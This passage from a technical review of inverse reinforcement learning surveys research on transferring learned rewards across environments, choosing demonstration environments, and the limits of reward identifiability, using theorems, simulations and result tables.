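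The learner gains nothing from the fact that one source environment usually leads to A and the other usually leads to B. If every action in the second environment led to A exactly 25% of the time, the two environments would rule out exactly the same rewards, because moving from one to the other would shift the outcome probabilities of every action by the same amount. The only informative difference is the extra percentage point for action 1 in A.

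### The angle between two environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use principal angles to measure the informative differences between environments. In each environment, the undetectable shaping terms form a flat surface through zero with one dimension per state. Constant rewards lie on this surface in every environment. In a two-state world, setting the constants aside leaves a single line of undetectable changes for each environment. A change that is undetectable in one environment shows up clearly in the other if their lines cross at a wide angle, but barely shows up if the lines are nearly parallel.

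With more states, the surfaces have more dimensions and several angles describe how they are tilted. Let U(P) be the set of all changes of the form v(s) − γE[v(s′)] under the dynamics P. The principal angles between P and P′ run from the smallest, θ₁, to the largest, θmax, and satisfy

cos θᵢ = max ⟨u, w⟩

where u is in U(P), w is in U(P′), both have length 1, and each is perpendicular to the directions from its own surface that produced the earlier angles. The first angle is always zero, because both surfaces contain the constants. The rank condition is the same as saying that the second angle is above zero.

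In the example above, the second angle is about 0.37 degrees. In the earlier two-state world and its version with swapped actions, it is about 56 degrees. Both pairs pass the rank test.

The first theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour concerns two source environments. Suppose both experts come within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. Then in any target environment whatever, a policy trained on that reward loses at most

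ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

where θ₂ is the second angle between the two sources, and η and σ are constants that depend on the environments and on how random the experts are. The proof has a simple geometric core. If the first expert is nearly optimal under the learned reward, that reward must lie close to the true one, apart from a shaping term for the first environment. The candidates therefore fill a thin slab around the first surface. The second expert confines them to another slab, and the learned reward has to lie where the two overlap. Slabs that cross at a wide angle overlap in a small region, while nearly parallel ones overlap in a long sliver, which can stretch all the way to the negative of the true reward. For the swapped worlds, 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is about 4.5. For the nearly parallel pair it is about 98,000.

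The second theorem concerns a reward learned in a single environment P⁰. In a target P, the loss is at most

(2/η) · max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θmax(P⁰, P) }

where D is the largest distance between any two rewards under consideration. The first term comes from imperfect fitting, and the second grows as the target moves away from the source. A reward from one kitchen should therefore work in a kitchen with nearly the same dynamics, even though the demonstrations don't identify it. Similar transition tables guarantee small angles, but the guarantee contains the factor γ/(1−γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99. For an agent that plans far ahead, "nearly the same" may have to be very near.

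One theorem supports using environments that differ and the other supports using environments that are alike, but they compare different pairs. Two sources should differ so that a mistake hidden in one is visible in the other, while a source and a target should be similar so that a mistake that does no harm in the source also does little harm in the target. Someone who can demonstrate in an environment close to a known target may therefore need only one source, but someone who doesn't know where the robot will end up needs sources that differ.

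The first theorem also extends to more than two sources, but only by using the pair with the widest second angle. It gives no credit for what a third or fourth environment adds, so it probably understates the value of having many. (Villin and colleagues prove that when a learner picks its source environments from a known set, its worst loss across that set falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations.)

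### How large the guarantees are in practice

The constants in these bounds are very large. For an entropy-regularised expert, the multiplier on ε̂ contains the factor exp(2R/((1−γ)λ)), where R is the size of the largest possible reward. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, this factor alone is about 485 million. For the swapped two-state worlds, with rewards between −1 and 1, the full formula gives a multiplier of about 6 × 10¹⁸. With a multiplier that large, no realistic amount of data makes ε̂ small enough for the bound to be informative.

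The bound is worse for a more decisive expert, and halving λ multiplies it by about a billion. This happens because the learner infers how bad an action is from how often the expert takes it, and a nearly deterministic expert hardly ever takes bad actions. In the original two-state world, an expert with λ = 1 picks the worse action in A 29% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it does so about once in 8,100 choices, so a few hundred demonstrations would probably contain no example. This is a problem for IRL because people usually look for the most skilled demonstrator they can find.

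The multiplier grows so large partly because of the assumed model of the expert. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also analyse Tsallis entropy, a different measure of how evenly the expert spreads its choices, under which an action's probability falls much more slowly as the action gets worse. The multiplier for the swapped worlds is then about 8 × 10¹², still far too large to be useful, though halving λ raises it only about fivefold. These are worst-case bounds that the researchers do not show to be tight, so a learner may do much better than the bounds guarantee.

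Fitting the reward also requires data. The analysed algorithm finds a good policy for its current reward in each source environment and compares how often that policy and the expert visit each state and take each action. It then raises the reward where the expert's frequency is higher and lowers it where the expert's frequency is lower. The number of demonstrations that guarantees a fit of ε̂ grows as 1/ε̂². For two experts in a world with two states and two actions, with ε̂ = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the proof requires about 16 million demonstrations from each, even when the absolute values of the reward's entries sum to at most 1. If the experts are somewhat worse than the model assumes, this adds an error that more demonstrations cannot reduce.

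A simulation tested whether the angle matters outside the worst case. An agent moves around a six-by-six grid, and wind sometimes pushes it one square further. One expert faces wind from one direction, and the other faces wind at right angles to it. The probability of a push is the same for both and is set at 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Each expert supplies between a thousand and a million demonstrations of 100 steps. The researchers drew ten true rewards at random, each giving 1 or −1 to ten combinations of square and action. They then used the learned rewards in two new environments. The first has full-strength wind from a new direction. The second has no wind, but the four movement actions are rotated, so that "right" moves the agent down.

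Stronger wind widened the second angle between the source environments. The learned rewards came closer to the true ones, and the policies trained on them performed better in both target environments, most clearly in the one with rotated actions. This is good evidence about the effect of diversity because the comparison can hold the number of environments and demonstrations fixed and vary only how much the environments differ. With weak wind, the result depended heavily on the random reward from which the algorithm started, as one would expect if a long, narrow set of rewards fits the data.

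More demonstrations also helped, but the method needed a lot of data. Even the smallest setting used 100,000 recorded choices per expert to determine 144 reward values. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest describing the reward with fewer numbers, as methods based on known features do.

### Errors that pass from the source to the target

The algorithm above can try out policies in the source environments any number of times. A hospital cannot do this with patients, so it has to work offline, using only existing records. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using two sets of records that contain no rewards. One shows an expert acting in the source environment, and the other shows what happened when someone acted, not necessarily well, in the target environment.

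The resulting policy can go wrong because the target records give an imperfect picture of the target's dynamics, or because the source records give an imperfect reward. The obvious procedure, which Hao and colleagues call modular, is to learn the reward first and then plan as if it were correct. Some of the error in that reward comes from having too few source records to estimate the source's dynamics accurately, and some is fitting error. The learner estimates long-run values in the source, which should satisfy a Bellman equation. Under this equation, the value of an action equals its immediate payoff plus the discounted value of what follows. In practice, the fitted values satisfy it only approximately, and the modular procedure treats the discrepancy as part of what the expert wants. If the discrepancy adds 0.5 to the reward for a state where the agent can stay, then with γ = 0.9 it adds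 5 to the apparent value of staying there forever.

The coupled estimator of Hao and colleagues solves the source and target equations together. Let b₁ be the amount by which the fitted values miss the source equation, and b₂ the amount by which they miss the target equation. Near the solution, the coupled estimator in effect works with

b₂ + (I − Π)(I − γ₁P₁)⁻¹b₁

instead of b₂ alone. The inverse matrix adds up the consequences of a source error over all later steps, and I − Π turns values into rewards by subtracting the value of a reference action. If the source dynamics are known, the extra term exactly replaces the fitted source values with the ones that would have solved the equation. The direct effect of the fitting error therefore cancels, leaving effects that shrink with the square of the errors. Errors in the estimated dynamics remain in both procedures. The guarantees also need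 the source records to cover the states and actions that the best target policy would use, so coupling is no substitute for varied demonstrations.

Hao and colleagues tested the method in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. The target differed from the source in how patients respond, the discount factor, and how random the policy should be. The target had 25,000 recorded episodes, compared with 2,500 for the source.

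| Randomness of the target policy (λ) | Squared error in state values, modular | Squared error in state values, coupled | Regret, modular | Regret, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.38 | 6.74 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.77 | 6.33 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.60 | 2.87 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

The coupled estimator predicted patient outcomes far more accurately than the modular one, but it chose only slightly better treatments, reducing regret by 1% to 4%. The two methods chose nearly the same treatments, and the modular one's errors were mostly in estimating how good those treatments were. The coupled estimator is therefore mainly useful for forecasting outcomes before deploying a policy.

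A variant that started from the modular solution and learned a correction had about the same regret as the coupled method, but its reward was much less accurate. At λ = 0.05, its reward had a squared error of 18.62, compared with 5.63 for the modular method and 4.76 for the coupled one. Its estimates for the reference action (giving no treatment) were poor, and that error carried over into all its other reward estimates.

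The analysis also assumes that the researcher has already fixed the average payoff in each state, for instance by setting the payoff of no treatment to zero. If that choice is wrong, the coupled estimator will produce a more precise estimate of the wrong reward and transfer it. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found this problem with the costs of switching land use.

### Choosing among the rewards that remain

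Often nobody can collect demonstrations in a second environment, so the learner has to act while several rewards still fit the demonstrations it has. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses how to estimate the whole set of feasible rewards instead of a single one. A robot must still choose among them eventually, because it can follow only one policy at a time.

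Most IRL methods return whichever member of the set their algorithm happens to reach. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the policy whose worst loss over the whole set is smallest:

min over π of max over r in F of [ J*(r) − J(π, r) ]

Here F is the feasible set, J(π, r) is the return of policy π in the target environment if r is the true reward, and J*(r) is the highest return any policy could achieve there. Suppose the cupboard door jams, and the demonstrations are consistent with two rewards.

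| Where the robot leaves the cup | Value under the first reward | Value under the second reward | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Open shelf | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sink | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A method that picks one of the rewards will choose the counter or the shelf, and may lose 0.8. The robust choice is the sink, which is best under neither reward but never loses more than 0.3. Lazzati and Metelli call this remaining worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the purpose at hand. Users can decide from it whether to go ahead or collect more demonstrations first, which they can't do from an arbitrarily chosen reward.

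The Rob-ReL algorithm solves a narrower problem than transfer. It estimates how strongly a person prefers one given policy to another. In the paper's example, a simulated person called Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2, and the task is to estimate how much she prefers always steering right on a road to always steering left. The correct answer is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons, are consistent with every answer from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary choice among the rewards that fit the feedback could be wrong by 1.64. The reported worst-case error is arguably more useful here than the estimate, because the range includes zero and so the feedback does not settle which policy Alice prefers.

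In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli themselves point out drawbacks of planning for the worst case. It can be too cautious because it gives far-fetched rewards as much weight as plausible ones, and the best policy for a new environment is generally hard to compute. The feasible set is also unbounded, so one must limit the size of the rewards, and it isn't clear how the choice of limit affects the result.

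That paper instead averages over the feasible set. This needs a weight for each reward, and the obvious choice, equal weight for all rewards with entries between −1 and 1, favours some policies over others before the learner has seen any data. The paper therefore adjusts these limits so that every policy the expert might have shown starts with the same weight. The policy with the smallest average loss is then the optimal policy for the average reward. For an expert that optimises perfectly, the average reward is 1 for the action the expert took in each state it visited and 0 for the other actions there. For an entropy-regularised expert, it is log π(a|s).

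Apart from scale, the second formula is Cao and colleagues' formula with v set to zero, a reward that tends to make an agent repeat the expert's old actions. Lazzati and Metelli saw this tendency when they moved an expert's reward to a ten-by-ten grid with the effects of the arrow keys reversed. Under the average reward for a perfect optimiser, the agent earns a point for pressing the key that the expert pressed in that square, even though the key now moves it the other way. The resulting policies were close to ones designed to reproduce the expert's visits and key presses as exactly as the new grid allowed. Averaging over all the rewards that one environment leaves possible therefore produces behaviour close to copying the expert.

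## Experiments that vary the environments in which the expert is shown

The proofs show an advantage to using demonstrations from different environments. Researchers have tested this in simulation by fixing the number of demonstrations and varying where the expert gives them. The expert may stay in one environment, visit random ones, take each available one in turn, or visit those an algorithm selects as likely to be most informative.

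### Picking the maze where a mistake would cost most

Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner change the environment between demonstrations. The learner keeps a sample of rewards that are plausible given everything it has seen so far. For the next demonstration it picks the environment T that solves

max over T of min over π of E[ V*(R,T) − V(π,R,T) ]

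R is a reward from the sample, V(π,R,T) is the value of policy π under R in environment T, and V*(R,T) is the highest value any policy could achieve under R in T. The inner part finds the policy with the smallest average regret, which is the best policy for the average reward in the sample. The outer part selects the environment where even this policy has high regret.

Suppose the learner has seen the expert walk to the nearest goal in a maze, and assigns equal probability to a second goal being in the left corner or the bottom corner. This uncertainty causes no regret in the original maze, because walking to the nearest goal is best either way. If a wall blocks the nearest goal, the agent must pick a corner, and with time to visit only one, it misses a reward of 1 half the time. Its average regret is 0.5, so the learner requests a demonstration in the blocked maze. Uncertainty about a square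 that no sensible route would cross doesn't add to the regret, so the learner doesn't request demonstrations to resolve it. If the largest regret across the available environments falls to zero, the average reward yields an optimal policy in all of them.

Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis let a learner vary the maze in which it saw the expert by adding obstacles to a base layout. Each maze had three goals worth 1 each and strips of lava worth −1, and the learner saw two demonstrations in each. After three mazes, it had identified all three goals in both base layouts tested. It also identified all the lava in one layout, but in the other it located the upper strips correctly and the lower ones only roughly. A learner that stayed in the base maze identified only the goal in the top right corner, because the expert went there every time.

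A third learner saw the expert in random mazes, where each square had an obstacle with probability 0.3. This is domain randomisation, which works well in reinforcement learning because a program can easily practise in thousands of random environments. With three demonstration mazes, the learner failed to find all the goals. Some of the mazes walled the expert in, which might have made the comparison unfair, so the researchers also ran a version that kept the squares around the start clear. Even with eight of these mazes, the learner did not find all three goals, because the top right goal was usually still the best one to walk to.

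Moving the walls in the maze test changed the dynamics, but it also sent the expert to parts of the maze that it would otherwise never have visited, so the test doesn't show which of these helped. Demonstrations from several starting squares in the original maze might also have revealed the other goals, but no learner was given such demonstrations.

A second test used random worlds with 50 states and 4 actions. One learner could choose environments for its ten demonstrations in which up to a quarter of each action's probability went to different next states than in a base environment. The researchers then trained policies on the learned rewards in 500 other environments. All three learners lost more as these environments differed more from the base, but the one that chose its environments lost less than the other two after every round. It also did slightly better in the base environment than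 the learner that had seen all its demonstrations there. The chosen environments probably took the expert through a wider range of states, since an advantage in the base environment can't come from handling new dynamics.

### Results with simulated bodies

A later version of the study, published in 2024 with Victor Villin as a third author, moved to continuous control. The learner now used adversarial IRL with one policy and one discriminator per environment and a single reward shared between them. The reward depended only on the state, since an action can have different effects in different environments. The learner compared its best guess with a few other fitted rewards, rather than using a large sample of plausible rewards, and chose the environment where they differed most in value.

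In the first task, the agent collects three targets in a maze in any order. In the others, standard simulated bodies learn to move. The table gives normalised scores in test environments that the learner had not seen, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One fixed environment | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
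| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | 27 |
| Ant | −86 | −95 | −97 | 69 |

On HalfCheetah and Hopper, several environments were clearly better than one, but it made no clear difference whether the learner chose them or drew them at random, since the margins of error for those two methods overlap. In the continuous maze, only chosen environments improved on a single fixed one. The possible mazes included a dummy in which the agent cannot move. The random learner sometimes used a demonstration on it, while the learner that chose its environments avoided it in all five runs, along with mazes that closely resembled the base maze.

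Reward learning did worse than plain copying on Swimmer and Ant. The test versions of these bodies were evidently similar enough to the original that a copied policy still worked, so a transferable reward could add little. Adversarial IRL fails on the standard Ant task even when the environment doesn't change, and adding more environments did not fix this. Fu and colleagues had used a modified ant for their crawling experiment.

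The continuous maze also gives an unusually clear example of a reward that fits its demonstrations too closely. In the fixed environment, the expert always collected the right target first, then the middle, then the left. Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis found that the reward learned there was high along that sequence and low elsewhere. If an obstacle cut off the right target, the reward penalised the agent for collecting the other two. The reward learned from chosen environments did not depend on the order and still rewarded the agent for collecting whatever targets it could reach.

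Choosing environments took a lot of computing time, because the learner had to train new policies for every candidate environment and every candidate reward before each choice. Five rounds took between half a day and a full day on one machine. That much computation is worthwhile when demonstrations are expensive, as they are from a surgeon, but not when they cost almost nothing.

### Measuring what each environment would add

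The regret rule came without a guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs. Villin and colleagues give one for a different rule, which measures information, as earlier, by how strongly the expert's policy in an environment would respond to each possible change in the reward. Their learner knows the dynamics of every environment on a fixed list and proceeds in two phases.

1. In the warm-up, it asks for a demonstration in each environment in turn, going round the list until its estimate of the reward is reliable enough to guide the later choices. (In the main experiments, this phase took a third of the budget.)
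2. It fits one reward to all the demonstrations so far.
3. Using that reward, it predicts how the expert would behave in every environment on the list, and so how much information a demonstration there would carry about each aspect of the reward.
4. It asks for the next demonstration in the environment whose information is largest relative to what it has already gathered on the same aspects, then fits the reward again and repeats from step 3.

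Let H be a matrix that adds up the information gathered so far and H_P the information that environment P would contribute. The information gain of P is

g(P) = ‖ H^(−1/2) H_P H^(−1/2) ‖

where the bars denote the largest eigenvalue. Suppose the reward has two unknown aspects, and the learner has gathered 100 units of information about one and 1 unit about the other. Kitchen A would add 5 units to the first aspect, a gain of 5/100 = 0.05. Kitchen B would add half a unit to the second, a gain of 0.5/1 = 0.5. The learner asks for kitchen B, though A offers ten times as much information in total. After that demonstration the gain of B falls to 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33, so the learner does not stay there forever.

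The same quantity also limits the loss. Villin and colleagues prove that, once the warm-up is long enough, the learned reward's loss in P is at most g(P) times a factor that is the same for every environment. An environment with a high gain is therefore both the place where the reward may transfer worst and the place where a demonstration would help most. If the learner always goes to the highest gain, then after n demonstrations its worst loss over the whole list is at most of the order of

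d* × d / n

leaving out logarithms. Here d counts the independent aspects of the reward that the environments on the list can reveal between them, and d* is a related quantity that grows when random transitions make the demonstrations noisier. The number of environments does not appear. If a list of N environments contains a single informative one and the rest are redundant, the analysis guarantees only d* × N / n for a learner that keeps taking them in turn.

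For an environment that is not on the list, the bound has a second term, which covers aspects of the reward that matter in that environment but that no environment on the list can reveal. Neither increasing n nor using a better rule to choose from the list can reduce this term. In the earlier example of ceiling lamps on timers, it is zero for another kitchen with a timer and can be large for one with a reachable switch.

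A third error comes from the expert. If she is not quite optimal for her true reward, the loss in each environment rises in proportion to her suboptimality, however many demonstrations she gives. If the learner misjudges how randomly she acts, this error grows with the square of the relative mistake, so a 20% mistake produces about four times as much error as a 10% one.

The guarantee requires an impractically long warm-up. With the settings Villin and colleagues use in their experiments, the learner would need more than a hundred million demonstrations before it could start choosing environments. Their experiments used a hundred demonstrations in total and worked best with no warm-up. The bound also favours choosing over rotation only when there are more than d environments. In their experiments d is probably well above the number of environments, so the proof does not explain the advantage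 they observed.

### Fixed, rotated and chosen environments compared

Villin and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison available because they ran all the main strategies with the same budget. Each world had 20 states and 5 actions, and each learner received 100 demonstrations of 100 steps from a list of ten environments. The researchers used an evolutionary search, guided by the principal angles between environments, to build four kinds of list. In the first, all ten environments gave the same information about the reward. In the second, rewards carried over well between any two environments. In the third, which was uniformly diverse, rewards carried over about equally poorly between every pair. In the fourth, rewards carried over much better between some pairs than others.

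When all ten environments were equivalent, the strategies performed about equally well, as expected, and copying the expert was competitive. With more diverse lists of environments, learners that stayed in one environment stopped improving while the others kept improving. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers tested every learner in 1,000 new environments and recorded its worst loss, multiplied here by 100.

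| Where the learner saw the expert | Uniformly diverse list | Unevenly diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One fixed environment, behaviour cloning | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Chosen by the earlier regret rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Chosen by information, after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Chosen by information from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |

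In the uniformly diverse lists, taking the environments in turn removed more than four fifths of the loss. Letting the learner choose among them removed only another 9%, and its choices were close to an even rotation. In the unevenly diverse lists, rotation removed a fifth of the loss, and letting the learner choose removed more than a third of what was left. In these lists, the learner mostly chose environments from which rewards transferred well to most of the others, along with the one that differed most from the rest. Someone who can't calculate information gains could imitate this by demonstrating mainly in typical kitchens and then in the most unusual one they can find.

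Rewards learned in one environment, the worst in the table, transferred slightly less well than policies cloned from one environment, in both kinds of list. This is consistent with the proofs above, since a reward that fits a single environment can have the expert's old actions built into it. The disadvantage lasted until the learner saw more than one environment.

Imitation can also benefit from varied environments. RIME, which trains one policy to imitate experts across several environments, had a worst loss of 4.91 in the uniformly diverse lists. This was much closer to the losses of rewards learned by rotation than to those of anything learned in a single environment, so most of the improvement in these lists came from the varied demonstrations, and less from inferring a reward. In the unevenly diverse lists, RIME's loss was 24.47, and a reward learned from chosen environments did about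 twice as well.

The second principal angle averaged about 33 degrees in the unevenly diverse lists and less than 2 degrees in the uniformly diverse ones, where the search had aimed for 45. By the pairwise theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, rewards learned from the unevenly diverse lists should transfer better, but they transferred worse. This doesn't show that diversity hurts, because the way the search altered environments may explain the result. It redirected transitions to the starting state, which can leave environments where several actions do the same thing and little can be learned from the expert's choices. The low losses for the uniformly diverse lists suggest that ten environments can determine a reward well even when any two of them are nearly parallel. That would fit the suspicion that bounds based on the best pair understate the value of having many environments.

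The training environments were all deterministic and the test environments were all random, so the table measures transfer to a new kind of environment. The warm-up mattered less than the choice of strategy. On the environments in the unevenly diverse lists themselves, spending a third of the budget on rotation made the final loss about 15% higher than choosing from the start, while rotating throughout made it about three times as high.

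Villin and colleagues also tested a learner that picks all its environments before seeing any demonstration, which would suit an expert who is available for only one afternoon. It calculates how much information the demonstrations would provide as if the expert acted at random. On the unevenly diverse lists of environments, its best version had a loss of 12.64 in new environments, as good as choosing each environment after seeing the earlier demonstrations. But it did worse than rotation in mazes, so choosing all the environments in advance is not a safe default.

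### What a blocked maze can reveal

The 100 mazes were seven squares by seven and ranged from almost empty to heavily walled. Each had three goals of random value where the agent could wait to collect reward, but in about a third of the mazes the expert could not reach any goal. A learner that chose its mazes from the start needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that going through the mazes in rotation reached with 100. With a warm-up, the learner caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

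The fivefold saving comes from a test with 100 mazes and 100 demonstrations, in which rotation visits every maze once. Many of these mazes are nearly the same as their neighbours, because the researchers built each one by adding walls to the one before. The loss is also the worst over these same 100 mazes, not over new ones. But choosing mazes also beat rotation with lists of 5 and 20, so the advantage does not depend on a long list.

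The learner often chose mazes in which every goal was out of reach. Villin and colleagues explain that such mazes can be useful because the simulated expert is entropy-regularised, so it moves evenly in all directions when it can reach nothing of value. If one of the open squares carried a hidden reward, the expert would tend to move towards it. Its even movement therefore shows that all the open squares are worth the same, which rules out many false rewards at once. Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis had described such mazes as yielding no information, and counted it in favour of their regret rule that it tends to avoid them.

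In the kitchen, this is like locking every cupboard and watching what the person does. If she wanders about without going to the window, the learner can stop suspecting that she cares about the window. That inference is sound for the simulated expert, which moves at random when there is nothing worth doing. But a real person would try the doors, look for a key or ask what was going on, and a learner that expected random movement would wrongly conclude that she values trying the doors. The maze result may therefore carry over to people less well than the rest of the study, because it depends on the expert moving at random.

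In worlds with only 20 or 49 states, the learner knew the dynamics of every environment exactly, solved each one again after every demonstration, and stored a separate reward value for every state and action. It could not do these things in a real kitchen. For larger problems, Villin and colleagues suggest using the last layer of a neural network as a smaller set of features, but they have not tested this. Errors in those features would bring back the overfitting that a complete table of states avoids.

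### A teacher who already knows the reward

In the studies above the learner chooses where to see the expert. Larian and colleagues give the choice to a teacher, who knows the true reward and wants to convey it with as little feedback as possible. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, w·φ, and every trajectory has a total Φ for each feature. Any noise-free piece of feedback that prefers one trajectory to another then gives an inequality,

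w · (Φ(preferred) − Φ(rejected)) ≥ 0

and the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities remain possible.

Under their theorem, feedback from one environment must leave the reward ambiguous if a second environment allows a difference in Φ between two trajectories that is not a linear combination of the differences possible in the first. Some wrong reward then agrees with all possible feedback in the first environment but contradicts feedback in the second. The proof constructs this reward from a direction u in which no two trajectories of the first environment differ but some trajectories of the second do. Adding a multiple of u to the true weights changes no preference in the first environment, but a large enough multiple reverses one in the second.

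Suppose noise is one of the features, and all the drawers in the first kitchen close silently. Every way of putting the cups away there is equally quiet, so a reward of 100 for noise is consistent with everything the person could show or say about that kitchen. In a kitchen with ordinary drawers, the same reward would make the robot slam them repeatedly.

Some environments leave less ambiguity about the reward. Larian and colleagues compare two small grids with the same two kinds of square, white and grey, in different layouts. Every reward that fits optimal behaviour in the first grid also fits it in the second, but the reverse is false. Teaching in the first grid is therefore enough for both, while teaching only in the second could produce a reward that fails in the first. Among 200 random layouts of six squares, some narrowed the reward to a small range of possible weights and others left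 most of the ambiguity in place. Choosing the first environment well can therefore matter as much as adding another.

To find a good set, the method treats teaching as a covering problem. The teacher lists every inequality that any feedback in any training environment could produce. It picks the environment that offers the most inequalities, then keeps adding the one that offers the most new ones until every inequality is covered. If kitchen A offers inequalities 1 to 4, B offers 4 and 5, and C offers 5 and 6, the teacher picks A and then C, and never uses B. The teacher then selects individual demonstrations or other feedback within the chosen environments in the same way.

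They tested this on 50 six-by-six grids and on 50 lava mazes with four known features, such as distance to the goal and contact with lava. They held out ten environments of each kind from teaching. For comparison, another teacher used the same number of pieces of feedback, drawn at random from all the training environments. Averaged over ten repetitions, rewards from the covering method had zero regret in the held-out grids and close to zero in the held-out lava mazes, while random teaching left clearly higher regret in both. One map of all 50 lava mazes shows an exception, with the covering method leaving an average regret of 0.188 when emergency stops were the only feedback.

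With demonstrations, the covering method produced a better reward than the random teacher while using fewer environments, averaging 4.3 grids and 5.5 lava mazes compared with the random teacher's 5.2 and 7.1. But the covering method also selected the individual demonstrations, and the experiment had no teacher that selected demonstrations carefully within random environments or within a single one. Larian and colleagues credit the choice of environments with much of the gain. Their theorem makes this plausible, but their comparison cannot separate the effect of choosing environments from the effect of choosing demonstrations.

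The most serious limit on the practical use of this result is that the teacher needs the true weights and the exact dynamics of every training environment to list the inequalities. A person who could supply the weights could give them to the robot directly, without demonstrating anything. The experiment is more useful for showing how little feedback could be enough, because about five well-chosen environments contained everything that the whole training set could reveal about these simple rewards. How close an ordinary person would come to choosing those five is unknown, and none of the three studies involved human demonstrators.

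### When a comparison is worth more than a demonstration

Larian and colleagues also asked which kind of feedback the teacher should give. They compared demonstrations with preferences between two trajectories, corrections of a robot's attempt, and emergency stops, which imply that standing still would be better than what the robot was about to do. In one small grid they gave the learner between 1 and 20 random pieces of feedback of a single kind and measured how much of the space of possible rewards remained.

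Demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every amount of feedback tested. Each one shows that the expert's action was at least as good as every alternative in each state it visits, so it supplies many inequalities, while a comparison supplies only one. After about 15 pieces of feedback, comparisons left almost as little ambiguity as demonstrations, but corrections and emergency stops levelled off early and left much of it unresolved. Counting pieces of feedback favors demonstrations, though, because choosing between two recordings usually takes a person less effort than doing the task.

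With unlimited feedback the order reverses, and comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity than demonstrations in all but degenerate environments. Demonstrations never show which of two outcomes the person prefers when a better one is available. In the kitchen where the cupboard may jam, for example, demonstrations with a working door don't show whether the person prefers the counter or the bin. The person could settle this by answering one question about the two, or by giving one demonstration with the door stuck.

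Random questions often teach the learner little, however. In the lava mazes, comparisons between random trajectories taught it less than emergency stops did, because the two trajectories seldom differed in whether they touched lava, which carried by far the largest penalty. People stopping a robot would tend to do so just before it reached the lava, as the simulated teacher did, so their feedback would cover the states where the reward matters most.

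## Experiments on one task: rewards that fit only the demonstrated states

In the experiments above, the walls, the dynamics or the whole maze changed between source and target. A household robot will often face a milder change, where the kitchen and the job stay the same but the cups start in the sink instead of on the table. Potential shaping does no harm here, because the dynamics stay fixed. Learned rewards still fail, often because training barely constrained their values away from the demonstrator's path.

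### A ridge along the demonstrated route

Many IRL methods, including adversarial IRL, descend from maximum-entropy IRL. It assumes that a demonstrator follows a trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp R(τ), where R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. The learner then minimises

−E_expert[R(τ)] + log Z

where Z adds up exp R(τ) over all possible trajectories. Without Z, the learner could raise the reward everywhere at no cost. If the reward has a separate value for each state, one training step changes the value of state s in proportion to

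(expert's visits to s) − (learner's visits to s)

where the learner's visits are those of a policy trained on the current reward.

Suppose a room has 50 squares, and the demonstrator always walks along the same ten, spending 10% of her time in each. The untrained learner wanders and spends 2% of its time in each of the 50. The first step changes each square's reward in proportion to the demonstrator's percentage minus the learner's, which is 8 on the route and −2 on the other 40 squares. Off the route, a square next to the goal loses as much reward as a square by the far wall. As the learner moves onto the route, its time in each route square approaches 10% and the difference there shrinks to zero. It also stops visiting the other squares, so their rewards stay where the early steps left them. The learned reward is therefore high along the route and low and nearly uniform everywhere else.

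This reward is enough for a policy that starts on the demonstrated route, but a policy that starts elsewhere earns about the same reward whichever way it moves, until it happens to reach the high-reward states along the route. A neural network widens this high-reward region by smoothing the values between neighbouring states, but the objective does not make the reward rise towards the goal.

The same thing can happen with a reward for progress. In *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity* (Lee, Szot and colleagues, 2021), a network estimates how close each state is to the goal. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) points out that this kind of training pushes the estimate towards zero in every state the agent explores. If those states include a shorter route than the demonstrator's, the agent has little incentive to explore it.

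### Judging a reward by the policy it trains

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the maximum-entropy objective with a test of how the reward affects a policy. The method repeats four steps.

1. The current policy collects trajectories, and the reward network scores every state in them.
2. A reinforcement learning update adjusts the policy to earn more of that reward.
3. The method measures how far the updated policy's actions are from the expert's in the demonstrated states.
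4. It calculates how the rewards used in step 2 affected that error, and changes the reward network to reduce it.

If ψ stands for the reward's parameters and θ for the policy's, the two levels are

θ′ = θ + α∇J(θ, R_ψ)

loss(ψ) = E_expert[ (π_θ′(s) − a)² ]

where J is the total reward the policy earns and α is the size of the update. The chain rule carries the error back through θ′ to ψ. Suppose the policy moves 0.2 to the right in a state where the expert moved 1.0. If a higher reward in some state further right would have made the update increase that 0.2, the method raises the reward there, even if no demonstration contains that state. Behaviour cloning would use the same error to change the policy directly, whereas BC-IRL uses it only to change the reward. It still measures the error only in demonstrated states, so what it learns about other states depends on how much they influence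 the policy on the demonstrated route.

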